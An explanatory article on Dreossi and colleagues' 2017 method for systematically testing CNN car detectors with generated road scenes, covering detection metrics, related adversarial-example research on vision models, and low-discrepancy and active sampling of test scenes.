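# Tommaso Dreossi's systematic testing of convolutional neural networks for autonomous driving

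## Car detectors, their errors, and the test proposed in 2017

Systematic testing of a neural network means running it on inputs chosen according to a plan, to learn where it fails as well as how often. *Systematic Testing of Convolutional Neural Networks for Autonomous Driving* (2017), by Tommaso Dreossi, Shromona Ghosh and colleagues, applied this idea to the part of a self-driving car that finds other cars in camera images. Their tool generates artificial road scenes from a few adjustable settings, such as a car's position on the road, then runs a car detector on each scene and plots the results over the road. The paper is short, with one small case study, but it belongs to a series in which the same Berkeley researchers looked for failures of learned vision systems and ways to repair them.

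### What a car detector returns

A detector takes in one picture, stored as a grid of pixels with red, green and blue values, and returns a list of rectangles, usually called boxes. Each box comes with a class, such as car or pedestrian, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. These detectors are convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which pass small filters over the picture in many successive layers. Training sets the filters' values, using pictures already labeled with the correct boxes.

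The 2017 tool could test three detectors. The best known is YOLO, a general-purpose detector that Redmon, Divvala and colleagues presented in *You Only Look Once* (2015). They built it for speed, and it processes the whole picture in a single pass, at 45 pictures per second. YOLO divides the picture into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, and each cell proposes two boxes, which makes 98 per picture. Each box consists of five numbers: the two coordinates of its centre, its width, its height and its confidence. For each cell, the network also estimates how probable each class is, assuming that the cell contains an object. Later versions have kept the name, and *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) counts YOLO among the most widely used detectors for real-time work, including autonomous driving.

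Wu, Wan and colleagues (2016) designed SqueezeDet, a detector for driving, to be small enough for the modest processors in a car. The network takes up less than 8 megabytes and detects three classes of object (cars, cyclists and pedestrians). It computes 15,048 candidate boxes from each picture and keeps the 64 with the highest confidence. Non-maximum suppression then deletes boxes that largely overlap a box with higher confidence.

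The third, *KittiBox*, is a set of scripts for training a fast car detector. *MultiNet* (Teichmann, Weber and colleagues, 2016) describes the detector's design. The network divides the picture into a grid of 39 by 12 cells, each 32 pixels square. For each cell, it estimates whether an object is present and gives the coordinates of a box around the object.

SqueezeDet and KittiBox are both trained on KITTI, a public collection of street pictures taken from a vehicle driving around Karlsruhe. The 2017 paper uses the KITTI format for its artificial scenes, which are 1242 pixels wide and 375 high. A colour picture of that size holds 1,397,250 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so nobody can test a detector on every possible picture.

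### When an answer counts as wrong

A predicted box can be slightly off, so its accuracy is usually measured on a scale called intersection over union (IoU). IoU is the area shared by the predicted box and the true box, divided by the total area they cover. It ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

Suppose a car fills a box 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and the detector returns a box of the same size 20 pixels too far to the right. The two boxes share 80 × 50 = 4,000 pixels and together cover 5,000 + 5,000 − 4,000 = 6,000, so the IoU is 0.67. If the shift is 40 pixels, they share 3,000 pixels out of 7,000, and the IoU drops to 0.43.

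A detector whose boxes are always off by the same number of pixels will score worse on distant cars than on near ones, because distant cars have smaller boxes. If the true box measures 50 by 25 pixels, a shift of 20 pixels lowers the IoU to 0.43. Redmon and colleagues list this effect among YOLO's limitations because their training procedure does not fully account for it. They also name badly placed boxes as the detector's main source of error.

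Confidence is easy to confuse with IoU because the definition of one contains the other. In both YOLO and SqueezeDet, the confidence of a box stands for

Pr(object) × IoU,

the probability that the box contains an object, multiplied by the overlap with the true box. On a new picture, however, the network has no access to the true box. The score is its estimate of a quantity that only someone who knows the right answer can measure. A detector can thus report high confidence in a box that is badly placed, or low confidence in one that fits, which is a reason to record both numbers.

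For a whole picture, or a whole collection, researchers count boxes. A true positive (tp) is a predicted box that matches a real object, a false positive (fp) is a predicted box that matches none, and a false negative (fn) is a real object that the detector has missed. Two ratios follow:

- precision = tp / (tp + fp), the share of the predicted boxes that are right;
- recall = tp / (tp + fn), the share of the real objects that the detector finds.

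Both depend on how much overlap counts as a match. Dreossi and colleagues plotted confidence and IoU as continuous values and set no threshold below which a value counts as a failure, although they refer to "misclassified" pictures throughout the 2017 paper.

In the 2018 follow-up by Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, a predicted box counts as a detection if its IoU with the true box is above 0.5. The 20-pixel shift in the example passes and the 40-pixel shift fails, because the limit is a third of the car's width. A box that fails counts as both a false positive and a missed car, so it lowers both precision and recall. A picture is misclassified, and therefore a counterexample, if either measure is below 0.75.

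The generated pictures in the follow-up contained only one, two or three cars, so under this rule a single error makes a picture a counterexample in all but one case. Missing one car lowers recall to two thirds or less. One extra box lowers precision below 0.75 unless the detector has also found all three cars, in which case precision is exactly 0.75.

Wu and colleagues set a stricter threshold when they sorted SqueezeDet's mistakes on KITTI. They required an IoU above 0.7, which makes even the 20-pixel shift an error. The number of counterexamples a test finds therefore depends partly on the threshold, and comparisons between tests need to use the same one. Their four types of mistake were badly placed boxes, wrong classes, missed objects (such as a car cut off and overlapped by others), and boxes drawn where there is no object, as when a car's reflection in a window misled the detector.

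### Looking for errors before the 2017 test

Researchers usually measure a detector on a held-out test set, a collection of labelled pictures not used in training. Wu and colleagues split 7,381 KITTI pictures at random into halves, trained SqueezeDet on one half and tested it on the other. The 64 most confident boxes per picture covered more than 80% of the objects, and all 15,048 candidate boxes covered 91%.

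These figures are averages over the streets that the KITTI vehicle drove. A recall of 91% does not show whether the missed objects are scattered or concentrated in one part of the road. Situations missing from the dataset do not affect the score.

A different line of work started from single pictures. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took a picture that a network classified correctly and looked for the smallest change to its pixel values that would make the network err. The result is a pixel-level adversarial example. Write x for the picture, with its m pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, f for the classifier, l for some wrong label and r for the change. The task is then to

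minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ.

Here ‖r‖₂ is the length of r, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The last condition keeps the result a valid picture. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they solved an easier problem that balances the size of the change against the network's training loss for the wrong label. They found such a change for every picture they tried, on all the networks they studied, and the altered pictures were hard to tell from the originals. Many of the altered pictures also caused errors in networks other than the one they were made for.

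In *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018) state the task more generally: minimise μ(δ) subject to F(x + δ) ∈ T. Here F is the network, x is the original picture, δ is the change, μ is any measure of its size, and T is the set of labels the attacker would accept. For plain misclassification, T contains every label except the one F gave x.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

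δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x)).

L is the network's loss, which training reduces. Its gradient ∇ₓ L(x) shows, for each pixel value, whether raising it would increase or decrease the loss. The method changes every pixel value by the same small amount ε in the direction that increases the loss. On a standard set of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25, it raised the error rate of a simple classifier to 99.9% and that of a stronger network to 89.4%. A larger ε makes an error more likely but also makes the change easier to see.

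Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the effect to the number of inputs. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size w, a well-aimed change of ε per input shifts the output by εwn, so changes too small to notice in any one pixel can add up to a large change in the output when there are many pixels. They argued that CNNs behave linearly enough to have the same problem. Research on it continues, as the title of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) indicates.

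An adversarial example shows that a very small change to one particular image can make a network give a wrong answer. A car maker can learn little from it about which traffic situations are dangerous, because the pixel changes that cause the error may not correspond to anything on a road.

A formal proof would settle far more than testing individual pictures, because it covers every picture in a given set. Dreossi and colleagues judged that proving a CNN always detects a particular object correctly had become "practically impossible". Existing methods used linear programming or SMT solvers, which are programs that decide whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions has a solution. In 2017 these methods usually worked only for restricted kinds of network and scaled badly.

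In *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) pointed out the further difficulty that researchers had not agreed on what it means for a learned vision component to be correct. A proof needs an exact statement to prove, and "this picture contains a car" is hard to turn into a formula over pixel values.

### The authors and the workshop

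The four authors, Dreossi, Ghosh, Alberto Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Sanjit Seshia, were pessimistic about proof although they specialised in it. They were at the University of California, Berkeley, in a group that works on formal methods, the mathematical specification and checking of hardware and software. When proof is out of reach, researchers in the field often turn to falsification, the search for an input on which the system breaks its specification, called a counterexample.

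Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia had already taken that approach earlier in 2017, in a NASA Formal Methods Symposium paper about an automatic emergency brake. Their picture generator varied a car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness of the scene. They tested classifiers, which only had to recognise that a picture contained a car. The later paper tested detectors, which must also locate the car, so its analysis used IoU.

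The new work went to Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Sydney. ICML's *Workshop Program* (2017) lists the date as 11 August and the organisers as Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Jacob Steinhardt, Adrian Weller and Smitha Milli. In their announcement, ICML's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, they ask when one can trust a system that has performed well in the past to keep doing so, and give self-driving cars as an example.

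Forrest Iandola and Kurt Keutzer gave the talk on behalf of the paper's four authors. Both had co-authored SqueezeDet, one of the two detectors in the paper's case study, and Keutzer also co-authored the group's 2018 follow-up.

### The test loop

The procedure itself is a short loop. It needs a modification space M, the set of all allowed settings of the scene, and a generation function γ, the rule that turns one setting into one picture. With f for the detector, the steps are:

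1. Sample a setting m from M, for example a car position and a level of contrast.
2. Draw the picture x = γ(m).
3. Run the detector on it to get the prediction y = f(x), with its boxes, classes and confidence scores.
4. Store m, x and y together in a record D.
5. Check a stopping condition on D, and go back to step 1 if D does not yet meet it.
6. Plot the contents of D.

Because the tool places the car, it has the true box and can compute the IoU without hand labelling. Storing the setting with the prediction lets the user trace a bad result to a place on the road. The loop uses only the detector's input and output, whereas the fast gradient sign method needs the gradient of the network's loss, which a tester who has only a finished detector may be unable to compute.

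Dreossi and colleagues give three example stopping conditions. The loop can end at the first misclassified picture, which suits a user who only wants to know whether the detector can fail within M. It can end after a fixed number of pictures, which was 1,000 in the case study. It can also end once the samples cover the modification space to a chosen degree, which suits a user who wants a map of the errors. To stop at the first misclassified picture, the user has to choose a threshold for failure before starting, because the 2017 paper doesn't set one.

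## Generating road scenes instead of altering pixels

The tester builds the modification space M by choosing which features of the scene may vary and giving each a range, usually scaled from 0 to 1. The generation function γ can then produce only a small subset X̃ of the set X of all possible pictures.

### Placing a car on the road

In the 2017 paper, Dreossi and colleagues illustrate this with three parameters: the car's sideways position, its depth (how far down the road it is) and the contrast of the picture. M is then a cube, [0, 1]³. At (0, 0, 0) the car is on the left and close to the camera, and the contrast is high. At (1, 0, 0) the car has moved to the right and nothing else has changed. At (1, 1, 1) the car is on the right and far away, and the contrast is low.

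The generator pastes a picture of a car onto a picture of a road. A distant car has to appear smaller and higher up than a near one, so the generator uses the vanishing point, where the edges of a straight road seem to meet. As the depth value approaches 1, the car moves towards this point and shrinks, keeping its proportions. The edges of the road limit how far the car can move sideways. Existing algorithms can find the edges and the vanishing point.

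On a flat, straight road, a car's width in the picture is proportional to its distance below the vanishing point. If a car 10 metres away appears 200 pixels wide, it should be 100 pixels wide halfway from there to the vanishing point, as if seen from 20 metres, and 50 pixels wide three quarters of the way, as if seen from 40 metres. If the depth parameter follows position in the picture, half of its range covers the road between 10 and 20 metres away, and the other half covers everything beyond. A test that spreads its samples evenly over M then samples near cars much more densely than distant ones.

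Pasting also determines the true box. If the generator halves the width and height of a 200 by 120 pixel cut-out and places its upper left corner at column 600 and row 180, the true box starts at that corner and measures 100 by 60 pixels.

### The 2018 generator

For their 2018 follow-up, Dreossi and colleagues built a larger version of their 2017 tool, which came with about a dozen backgrounds and car models. The new version had 35 backgrounds, including deserts, forests and freeways, and 36 car models seen from the front or the rear. Fourteen values determine each picture's background, its one, two or three cars and their positions, and its brightness, sharpness, contrast and colour. With three cars, the choice of background and models alone allows 35 × 36³ combinations, or more than 1.6 million.

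A person draws a trapezoid on each background to mark where cars may stand, and sets the size of a car at the trapezoid's near and far edges. The generator interpolates between these sizes. It also checks that the cars are visible, since one could hide another.

To measure how different two pictures are, the paper defines a distance between their settings:

d(m, m′) = k + ‖m₅…₁₄ − m′₅…₁₄‖₂.

The first term, k, is the number of differences among the first four entries, which select the background and the car models. The second term is the straight-line distance between the other ten entries, which hold the positions and the picture adjustments. In the paper's example, two pictures show the same road and the same cars, but one car has moved from (0.50, 0.41) to (0.20, 0.80), which gives a distance of 0.48. Changing the background and one car model instead gives a distance of 2.0.

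The measure is rough. Replacing a family car with a nearly identical model adds 1, the same as replacing it with a sports car and twice as much as the move in the example. Different scales would change which pictures count as similar.

### How generated pictures can mislead

A pasted car may have a hard outline or be lit from the opposite side to the trees behind it. Neither paper describes adding a shadow under the car, so it can seem to float. A detector trained on photographs might miss such a car because the picture looks wrong, although it would find a real car in the same place. Or the sharp outline may make a pasted car easier to find than a real one.

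In 2018 the group avoided part of this problem by also training the detector on pictures from the generator. Training and test pictures then had the same artefacts, which made comparisons between training methods fair. The group left photographs of real roads to future work.

A car could also be placed in the wrong lane. The trapezoid keeps cars out of the trees, but the papers give no rule about the direction of travel, so a car seen from behind could end up in the oncoming lane. This is rare but possible on a real road, so a tester has to decide whether an error in such a scene matters.

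The choice of parameters limits the test more than any of these flaws do. The three-parameter example contains no rain, lorries or pedestrians, so sampling cannot uncover errors that depend on them. Moving a car also changes what lies behind it, perhaps from a dark hedge to a pale wall, so a detector that fails at one spot may be failing because of the wall rather than the car's position.

A later experiment in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, ran into this difficulty. The Lamarr Institute's *An Approach to Granular Testing of Deep Neural Networks* describes how researchers moved a pedestrian around a scene and measured the IoU at each position. The network did better on near pedestrians than on distant ones, as expected, but the results were not symmetric, so something other than distance was also affecting them. The article warns that a weak spot may come from several features together,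 such as location, contrast and partial occlusion.

A three-dimensional simulator can calculate shadows and perspective, but its scenes still differ from real ones. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a camouflage pattern for cars, developed in CARLA to fool detectors and then applied to a 1:18 scale model. The pattern on the model succeeded against CNNs 72.76% of the time, less often than in simulation. The paper attributes the drop mainly to differences between CARLA's scenes and the physical test sites.

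### Two kinds of test, and some in between

The example space has three parameters, so trying ten values of each takes 1,000 pictures. A KITTI-sized picture has 1,397,250 pixel values, and trying ten settings for each of them would take 10 to the power of 1,397,250 pictures. A pixel attack therefore needs guidance, usually from the gradient of the network's loss, while the scene test can work without that gradient.

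The two methods partly overlap. In *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, Dreossi and colleagues describe a pixel attack for an attacker who can see only the target network's answers. The attacker trains a substitute network, uses its gradients to alter a picture, and tries that picture on the target. If the picture doesn't fool the target, the attacker adds it and the target's answer to the substitute's training data and repeats the process.

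The aims differ more clearly. A pixel attack searches for a change that an adversary could make, whereas the 2017 tool generates a new image of a situation that might arise without an adversary. Two other methods fall between these.

Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) published DeepTest in the same month as the workshop paper. It applies nine kinds of change to existing road pictures: brightness, contrast, shifting, scaling, shearing, rotation, blur, fog and rain. It changes brightness by adding a constant to every pixel value and contrast by multiplying every pixel value by a constant, and it adds fog and rain with Photoshop filters. DeepTest combines changes that activate neurons earlier pictures left inactive, on the assumption that this exercises different parts of the network.

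The networks it tested, three high-ranking entries in a competition run by the online school Udacity, produce a steering angle instead of boxes. A foggy version of a picture has no separately measured correct angle. Tian and colleagues therefore assumed that a driver would steer almost the same way as in the original, and reported an error when

(θ̂ − θₜ)² > λ · MSE.

θ̂ is the human driver's angle for the original picture, θₜ is the network's angle for the changed one, and MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original pictures. The tester chooses the tolerance λ. With λ = 5, they counted 6,339 errors and, after looking at the pictures, judged 130 of them to be false alarms.

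The total is a poor guide to the typical network or the typical change, because one network under fog accounts for 4,112 of the errors, almost two thirds. The tolerance matters just as much. Raising λ from 1 to 10 cuts the errors under rain from 6,133 to 63. Tian and colleagues also acknowledge that their rain and fog may not be exactly reproducible in reality, because details such as the position of the sun and the size of the drops affect a real picture. DeepTest keeps the real road and cars, so it avoids the artefacts that pasting creates, but it cannot move one car to another lane.

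Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, changed only colour. They shifted every pixel's hue (position on the colour wheel) by one amount and its saturation (how strong the colour is) by another, and left its value (brightness) alone. They reasoned that people recognise objects mainly by shape, so they would still recognise a blue frog as a frog. The search tried up to 1,000 random shifts per picture and needed no gradients.

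On CIFAR10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, accuracy fell from 93.6% to 5.7%. For more than 14% of the pictures, the first random shift of hue was enough to cause an error. They also attacked a network that other researchers had trained to withstand small pixel changes. That training gave almost no protection against colour shifts, and accuracy fell from 87.3% to 8.4%. When they trained a network on colour-shifted pictures, its accuracy under attack was 69.1%, though they expected it to remain vulnerable to other changes of this type.

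| Method | What it varies | Starting point | How it searches | Where the right answer comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | Every pixel value, by a small ε | Existing picture | Gradient of the loss | Label of the original |
| DeepTest (Tian and colleagues) | Nine effects, including blur, fog and rain | Existing picture | Combinations that activate new neurons | Steering angle for the original |
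| Colour shift (Hosseini and Poovendran) | Hue and saturation | Existing picture | Random trials | Label of the original |
| 2017 scene generator (Dreossi and colleagues) | Car position and picture settings | New picture | Detector's answers only | The generator's own placement |

### One definition for both

Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, fitted these searches into a single definition. Given an input x, the adversary looks for another input x* that meets three conditions:

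1. Admissibility: x* belongs to a set X̃ of allowed inputs.
2. Distance: a measure μ(x, x*) satisfies a bound α.
3. Target behaviour: the network's response to x* is wrong in the way the adversary wants, by at least β.

In the pixel attack of Szegedy and colleagues, X̃ contains every valid picture, μ is the length of the pixel change, and the adversary makes α as small as possible. In a scene search, X̃ contains only pictures that the generator can draw, and μ measures the distance between the scene settings of two counterexamples. The search looks for several counterexamples that are far apart, so it makes α as large as possible. The paper prints this condition as μ ≤ α, but keeping the counterexamples apart requires μ ≥ α. The paper's scene version also counts an input only if the whole vehicle breaks a requirement, which the 2017 detector test did not check.

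The choice of μ decides what counts as a small change. If pixel values are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, brightening a whole KITTI-sized picture by 10 of the 255 steps makes a change of length (10/255) × √1,397,250, or about 46. Erasing a distant car of 20 by 10 pixels by changing each of its 600 values by 0.5 makes a change of length 0.5 × √600, or about 12. Measured in pixels, removing the car is a much smaller change than brightening the picture. A distance between scene settings can reverse this order if the presence of the car is one of the settings.

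The two searches also cover different pictures. Adversarial noise usually produces a picture that no setting in M would generate, so even an exhaustive scene test would miss it. A pixel attack limited to small changes will not find an error that appears only when a car moves to the other side of the road.

### Do pixel attacks survive on a real road?

In *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, Dreossi and colleagues argue that testers should prioritize changes that are meaningful in the application, because these are more likely to arise naturally, though they call arbitrary changes "worth considering with a security mind set". The importance of pixel attacks in driving depends partly on whether they work outside a computer. Editing pixels directly requires control of the camera's data. An attacker without that control has to alter an object, which the camera then sees from constantly changing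 distances and angles.

In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues reported in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that these changes destroy most of the effect. They printed altered pictures of stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. At 0.5 metres, YOLO detected 65% of the unaltered signs and 29% of those altered with their iterative method. At 1.5 metres, it detected 28% and 27%, so the attack had practically stopped working.

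The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's title. YOLO missed most of the unaltered signs at 1.5 metres, so the attack had few detections to disrupt at that distance. One pattern, made with the fast gradient sign method to fool a classifier, became more effective with distance. At 1.5 metres, recognition was 7%, compared with 30% for clean signs. Lu and colleagues suggested that this pattern was easier to see from further away because it was coarser. They tested no method designed to find a pattern that would work at many distances.

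Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, did exactly that. Instead of fooling the network on one picture, they maximised the average

E[log P(yₜ | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x))].

The average is taken over random transformations t, such as changes of distance, rotation and lighting. P is the probability that the network assigns to the attacker's chosen label yₜ, and the second term penalises visible changes. The method alters an object's surface while varying some of the conditions that a scene test also varies. The network classified a 3D-printed turtle made this way as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and as a turtle in only 2.

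Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. They designed the pattern using photographs taken from different distances and angles, along with computer-generated variations, and restricted it to patches that could pass for graffiti. The stickers made a classifier misidentify the sign in 84.8% of video frames recorded from a moving car.

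Both results concerned classifiers. In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the sticker videos for *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. Eykholt and colleagues had cropped each frame to the sign and resized it before classifying it, which removes much of the effect of distance. A detector has to find the sign itself, and the boxes it draws are never quite exact, so the pattern also has to work when it is off-centre.

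The objection held for about two months, until December, when Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) themselves fooled both detectors in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*. Their attacks also worked with physical objects, although the changes had to be large. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) then adapted their own method in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*. They lowered the highest stop-sign probability in any of YOLO's boxes until it fell below the detection threshold, while varying the sign's size and position. Outdoors, YOLO missed a sign covered by their poster in 72.5% of frames and one with stickers in 63.5%. The poster also fooled Faster R-CNN, but in only 40.2% of outdoor frames.

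Commercial cars are harder to attack because attackers usually cannot inspect the network. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at a security conference in February 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues ran a broader test of published attacks on four car models, using stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. The attacks had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations of car, sign and attack. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, although an attack worked every time against certain systems.

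One likely reason is that these cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it. An attack that hides a sign has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it, whereas a fake sign has to be detected only once. If there are ten such moments and an attack succeeds at each independently with probability 0.9, it hides a sign with probability 0.9¹⁰, about 35%, but a fake sign is almost certain to register. When Wang and colleagues took this memory into account, some attacks with reported success rates of roughly 50% to 90% succeeded at most 6.6% of the time, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the network.

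In *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, Yan and Yin (2025) nevertheless call adversarial examples "a huge risk." The commercial tests suggest that the danger varies greatly between cars, and a success rate measured on a single network predicts it poorly. Newer tools let testers study deliberate attacks and ordinary scene changes together. *MetAdv* (2025) describes a platform that generates difficult driving scenarios in CARLA, adds digital or physical attacks to them, and can send the simulator's commands to real vehicles.

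## Choosing which scenes to test

The 2017 paper describes three ways of choosing settings from the modification space: Halton sequences, lattice sequences, and an active search that learns from earlier results. Its one reported experiment used a Halton sequence to choose the settings for all 1,000 pictures. Dreossi and colleagues published a measured comparison of sampling methods in their 2018 follow-up. They kept Halton sequences but left out lattice sequences and the 2017 form of active search. They added uniform random sampling, random sampling with a minimum distance between counterexamples, and cross-entropy sampling.

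### Measuring how evenly points fill a box

Random points form clumps and leave gaps, and discrepancy measures how badly they do so. Take m points in the unit box and any smaller box J inside it. The discrepancy of J is

D(J) = |#(J)/m − vol(J)|,

where #(J) is the number of points in J and vol(J) is its volume. Suppose J covers the left half of the road and the nearer half of the depth range, which gives it a volume of 0.25. If 31 of 100 pictures have the car in that area, the discrepancy is 0.06.

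The star-discrepancy of a set of points is the largest such difference over many boxes. The 2017 paper uses every box inside the unit box, whereas the usual definition uses only boxes with one corner at the origin (Owen, 2026, *Randomized quasi-Monte Carlo integration*). The origin has no special importance, but the restriction makes proofs easier. In s dimensions, the largest difference over all boxes is at most 2ˢ times the largest over boxes with a corner at the origin, a factor of 8 for three scene parameters.

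A low-discrepancy sequence keeps the star discrepancy small. In slides on testing, Dang (2018) gives a value of 0.05 for 100 Halton points and 0.1 for 100 pseudorandom points.

A regular grid looks even but has a high discrepancy. A grid of 10 × 10 × 10 settings yields 1,000 pictures with only ten different depths. A very thin slab around one of those depths contains 100 of the pictures but almost no volume, so its discrepancy is close to 0.1. If the detector fails only at depths between two layers of the grid, none of the 1,000 pictures will reveal the problem.

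### Halton and lattice sequences

A Halton sequence uses a different prime number as the base for each parameter. The i-th value of a parameter is i written in that base, with its digits reversed and placed after the point. In base 2, the number 3 is 11, which becomes 0.11, or 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. In base 3, it is 10, which becomes 0.01, or 1/9. In base 5, it is 3, which becomes 0.3, or 3/5.

With bases 2, 3 and 5 for sideways position, depth and contrast, the first three points give these pictures:

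- (1/2, 1/3, 1/5): the car is in the middle of the road, a third of the way along the depth range, and the contrast is fairly high.
- (1/4, 2/3, 2/5): the car is left of centre and further away, with contrast slightly above the midpoint.
- (3/4, 1/9, 3/5): the car is on the right and close to the camera, with contrast slightly below the midpoint.

The next sideways values, 1/8, 5/8, 3/8 and 7/8, fall in the gaps between the first three and the edges of the road. Owen describes an exact form of this evenness for bases 2 and 3. If a tester divides the sideways range into 8 strips and the depth range into 9, any 72 consecutive Halton points put exactly one car in each cell. With 72 random points, about 26 cells would be empty on average.

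The i-th of m lattice points in n dimensions is

(i/m, {iα₁}, …, {iαₙ₋₁}),

where α₁ to αₙ₋₁ are irrational numbers and the braces mean that only the part after the decimal point counts. With m = 1,000 and the golden ratio 1.618… as α₁, the first points are (0.001, 0.618), (0.002, 0.236) and (0.003, 0.854). The second coordinate jumps around, but the first moves steadily from 0 to 1. If it stands for the car's sideways position and the tester stops after 100 pictures, the car will never have left the leftmost tenth of the road. A lattice therefore suits a test with a fixed number of pictures, whereas a tester can stop a Halton sequence at any point and still have fairly even coverage.

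In their paper on emergency braking, Dreossi and colleagues tested two image classifiers on 1,000 lattice points. One misclassified picture was surrounded by correctly classified ones. The 2017 paper argues that uniform sampling would have difficulty finding such cases, but one example, with no random sampling run for comparison, is weak evidence.

### How good the coverage is

The 2017 paper's claim that these sequences "ensure an optimal coverage" of the modification space is too strong if taken literally. Ait Abderrahim, Doerr and Durand (2026) report in *Generating Point Sets of Low Star Discrepancy by Optimizing Kronecker Constructions* that the optimal sets in three dimensions are known only for up to 8 points.

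They also showed that standard sequences can be improved on. They built Kronecker sets with the lattice formula and used a computer search to choose the values of α. For 1,000 points in three dimensions, the best set had a star-discrepancy of 0.0066, compared with 0.0084 for a Sobol' sequence, another standard choice that the 2017 paper mentions. The choice of α matters a great deal, and values tuned on small sets did worse than Sobol' at 5,000 points (0.0049 against 0.0026). In four dimensions, the search found no values that beat the best existing sets.

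The 2018 generator has 14 parameters, and a plain Halton sequence covers that many dimensions less evenly. The last two coordinates use the 13th and 14th primes, 41 and 43, as their bases. Until a point's index i reaches 41, it is a single digit in both bases, so the two coordinates are i/41 and i/43. The tenth point has 0.244 and 0.233, and the fortieth has 0.976 and 0.930. If these coordinates control contrast and colour, both increase together over the first 40 pictures, so none of those pictures combines a high value of one with a low value of the other.

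*A randomized Halton algorithm in R* (Owen, 2017) describes this striping and a remedy called scrambling, which replaces each digit with another using a fixed or random permutation. Adding the same random shift to every point does not help, because it only moves the stripes. A simpler precaution is to give the smallest primes to the parameters that matter most, such as the car's position.

The mathematical guarantee also weakens as the number of parameters grows. For n Halton points in s dimensions, the bound on star-discrepancy is proportional to (log n)ˢ/n. This expression starts to fall after about 20 points with three parameters, but only after about 1.2 million (e¹⁴) with 14. Owen notes that real errors are far smaller than such bounds suggest, so the sequence may still work well with 1,000 pictures, but the theory doesn't guarantee it.

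### Searching where the detector is weak

If the test pictures cover the possible scenes evenly, many of them show scenes that the detector handles easily. Dreossi and colleagues therefore proposed an active search, which uses the scores so far to choose the next picture. It models the score with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a score μ(u) for every untested setting u and gives a standard deviation σ(u) for how uncertain that prediction is.

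The model depends on a kernel k(u, u′), which specifies how closely the scores at two settings should be related. If y lists the scores already measured, then

μ(u) = k(u)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ y,

σ²(u) = k(u, u) − k(u)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ k(u).

Here k(u) lists the kernel values between u and each tested setting, K holds the kernel values between the tested settings themselves, s² is the variance of the measurement noise and I is the identity matrix. The next setting is the one that minimises

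μ(u) − √β · σ(u).

The first term favours settings with a low predicted score, which are likely to be counterexamples. The second favours settings about which the model has little information. The constant β sets the balance between them.

Suppose only the sideways position varies, and the detector has scored 0.9 on a picture at position 0.2 and 0.4 on a picture at position 0.8. Assume a prior mean of zero, negligible noise and the kernel exp(−(u − u′)²/(2 × 0.2²)), which is 1 for identical positions and falls to 0.61 for positions 0.2 apart. The tester must choose between positions 0.5 and 0.9. Position 0.5 is equally far from both earlier pictures, so its kernel value with each is 0.32. Position 0.9 is close to the second picture, with a kernel value of 0.88, and almost unrelated to the first.

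| Position | Predicted score μ | Standard deviation σ | μ − σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.89 | −0.47 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.47 | −0.12 |

When the multiplier √β is 1, the search tests the point 0.5, where its score prediction is most uncertain. Lowering the multiplier to 0 makes it test 0.9 instead, next to the point with the lower of the two known scores.

If every position from 0 to 1 is available, however, the formula selects 1.0 with either multiplier. This is a side effect of the zero prior mean, which the paper assumes "without loss of generality". The prediction falls back towards zero far from any tested picture, and a detector score of zero means complete failure, so the search tends towards unexplored settings even when the multiplier is 0. Subtracting the average score, here 0.65, before fitting the model removes the effect. With a multiplier of 0, the search would then stay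 beside position 0.8.

The choice of score also affects which errors the search finds. A search for low confidence will tend to miss pictures in which the detector draws a misplaced box with high confidence. Finding those requires a search for low IoU.

### The 2018 comparison

Cross-entropy sampling, the active method in the 2018 paper, uses a probability distribution over settings instead of a predicted score for each one. It draws a batch of settings, finds those on which the detector does worst, shifts the distribution towards them and repeats. Suppose the sideways range is divided into ten equal sections, and in six of the ten worst pictures the car is in the rightmost section. The simplest form of the method then places the car in that section in about 60% of the next batch.

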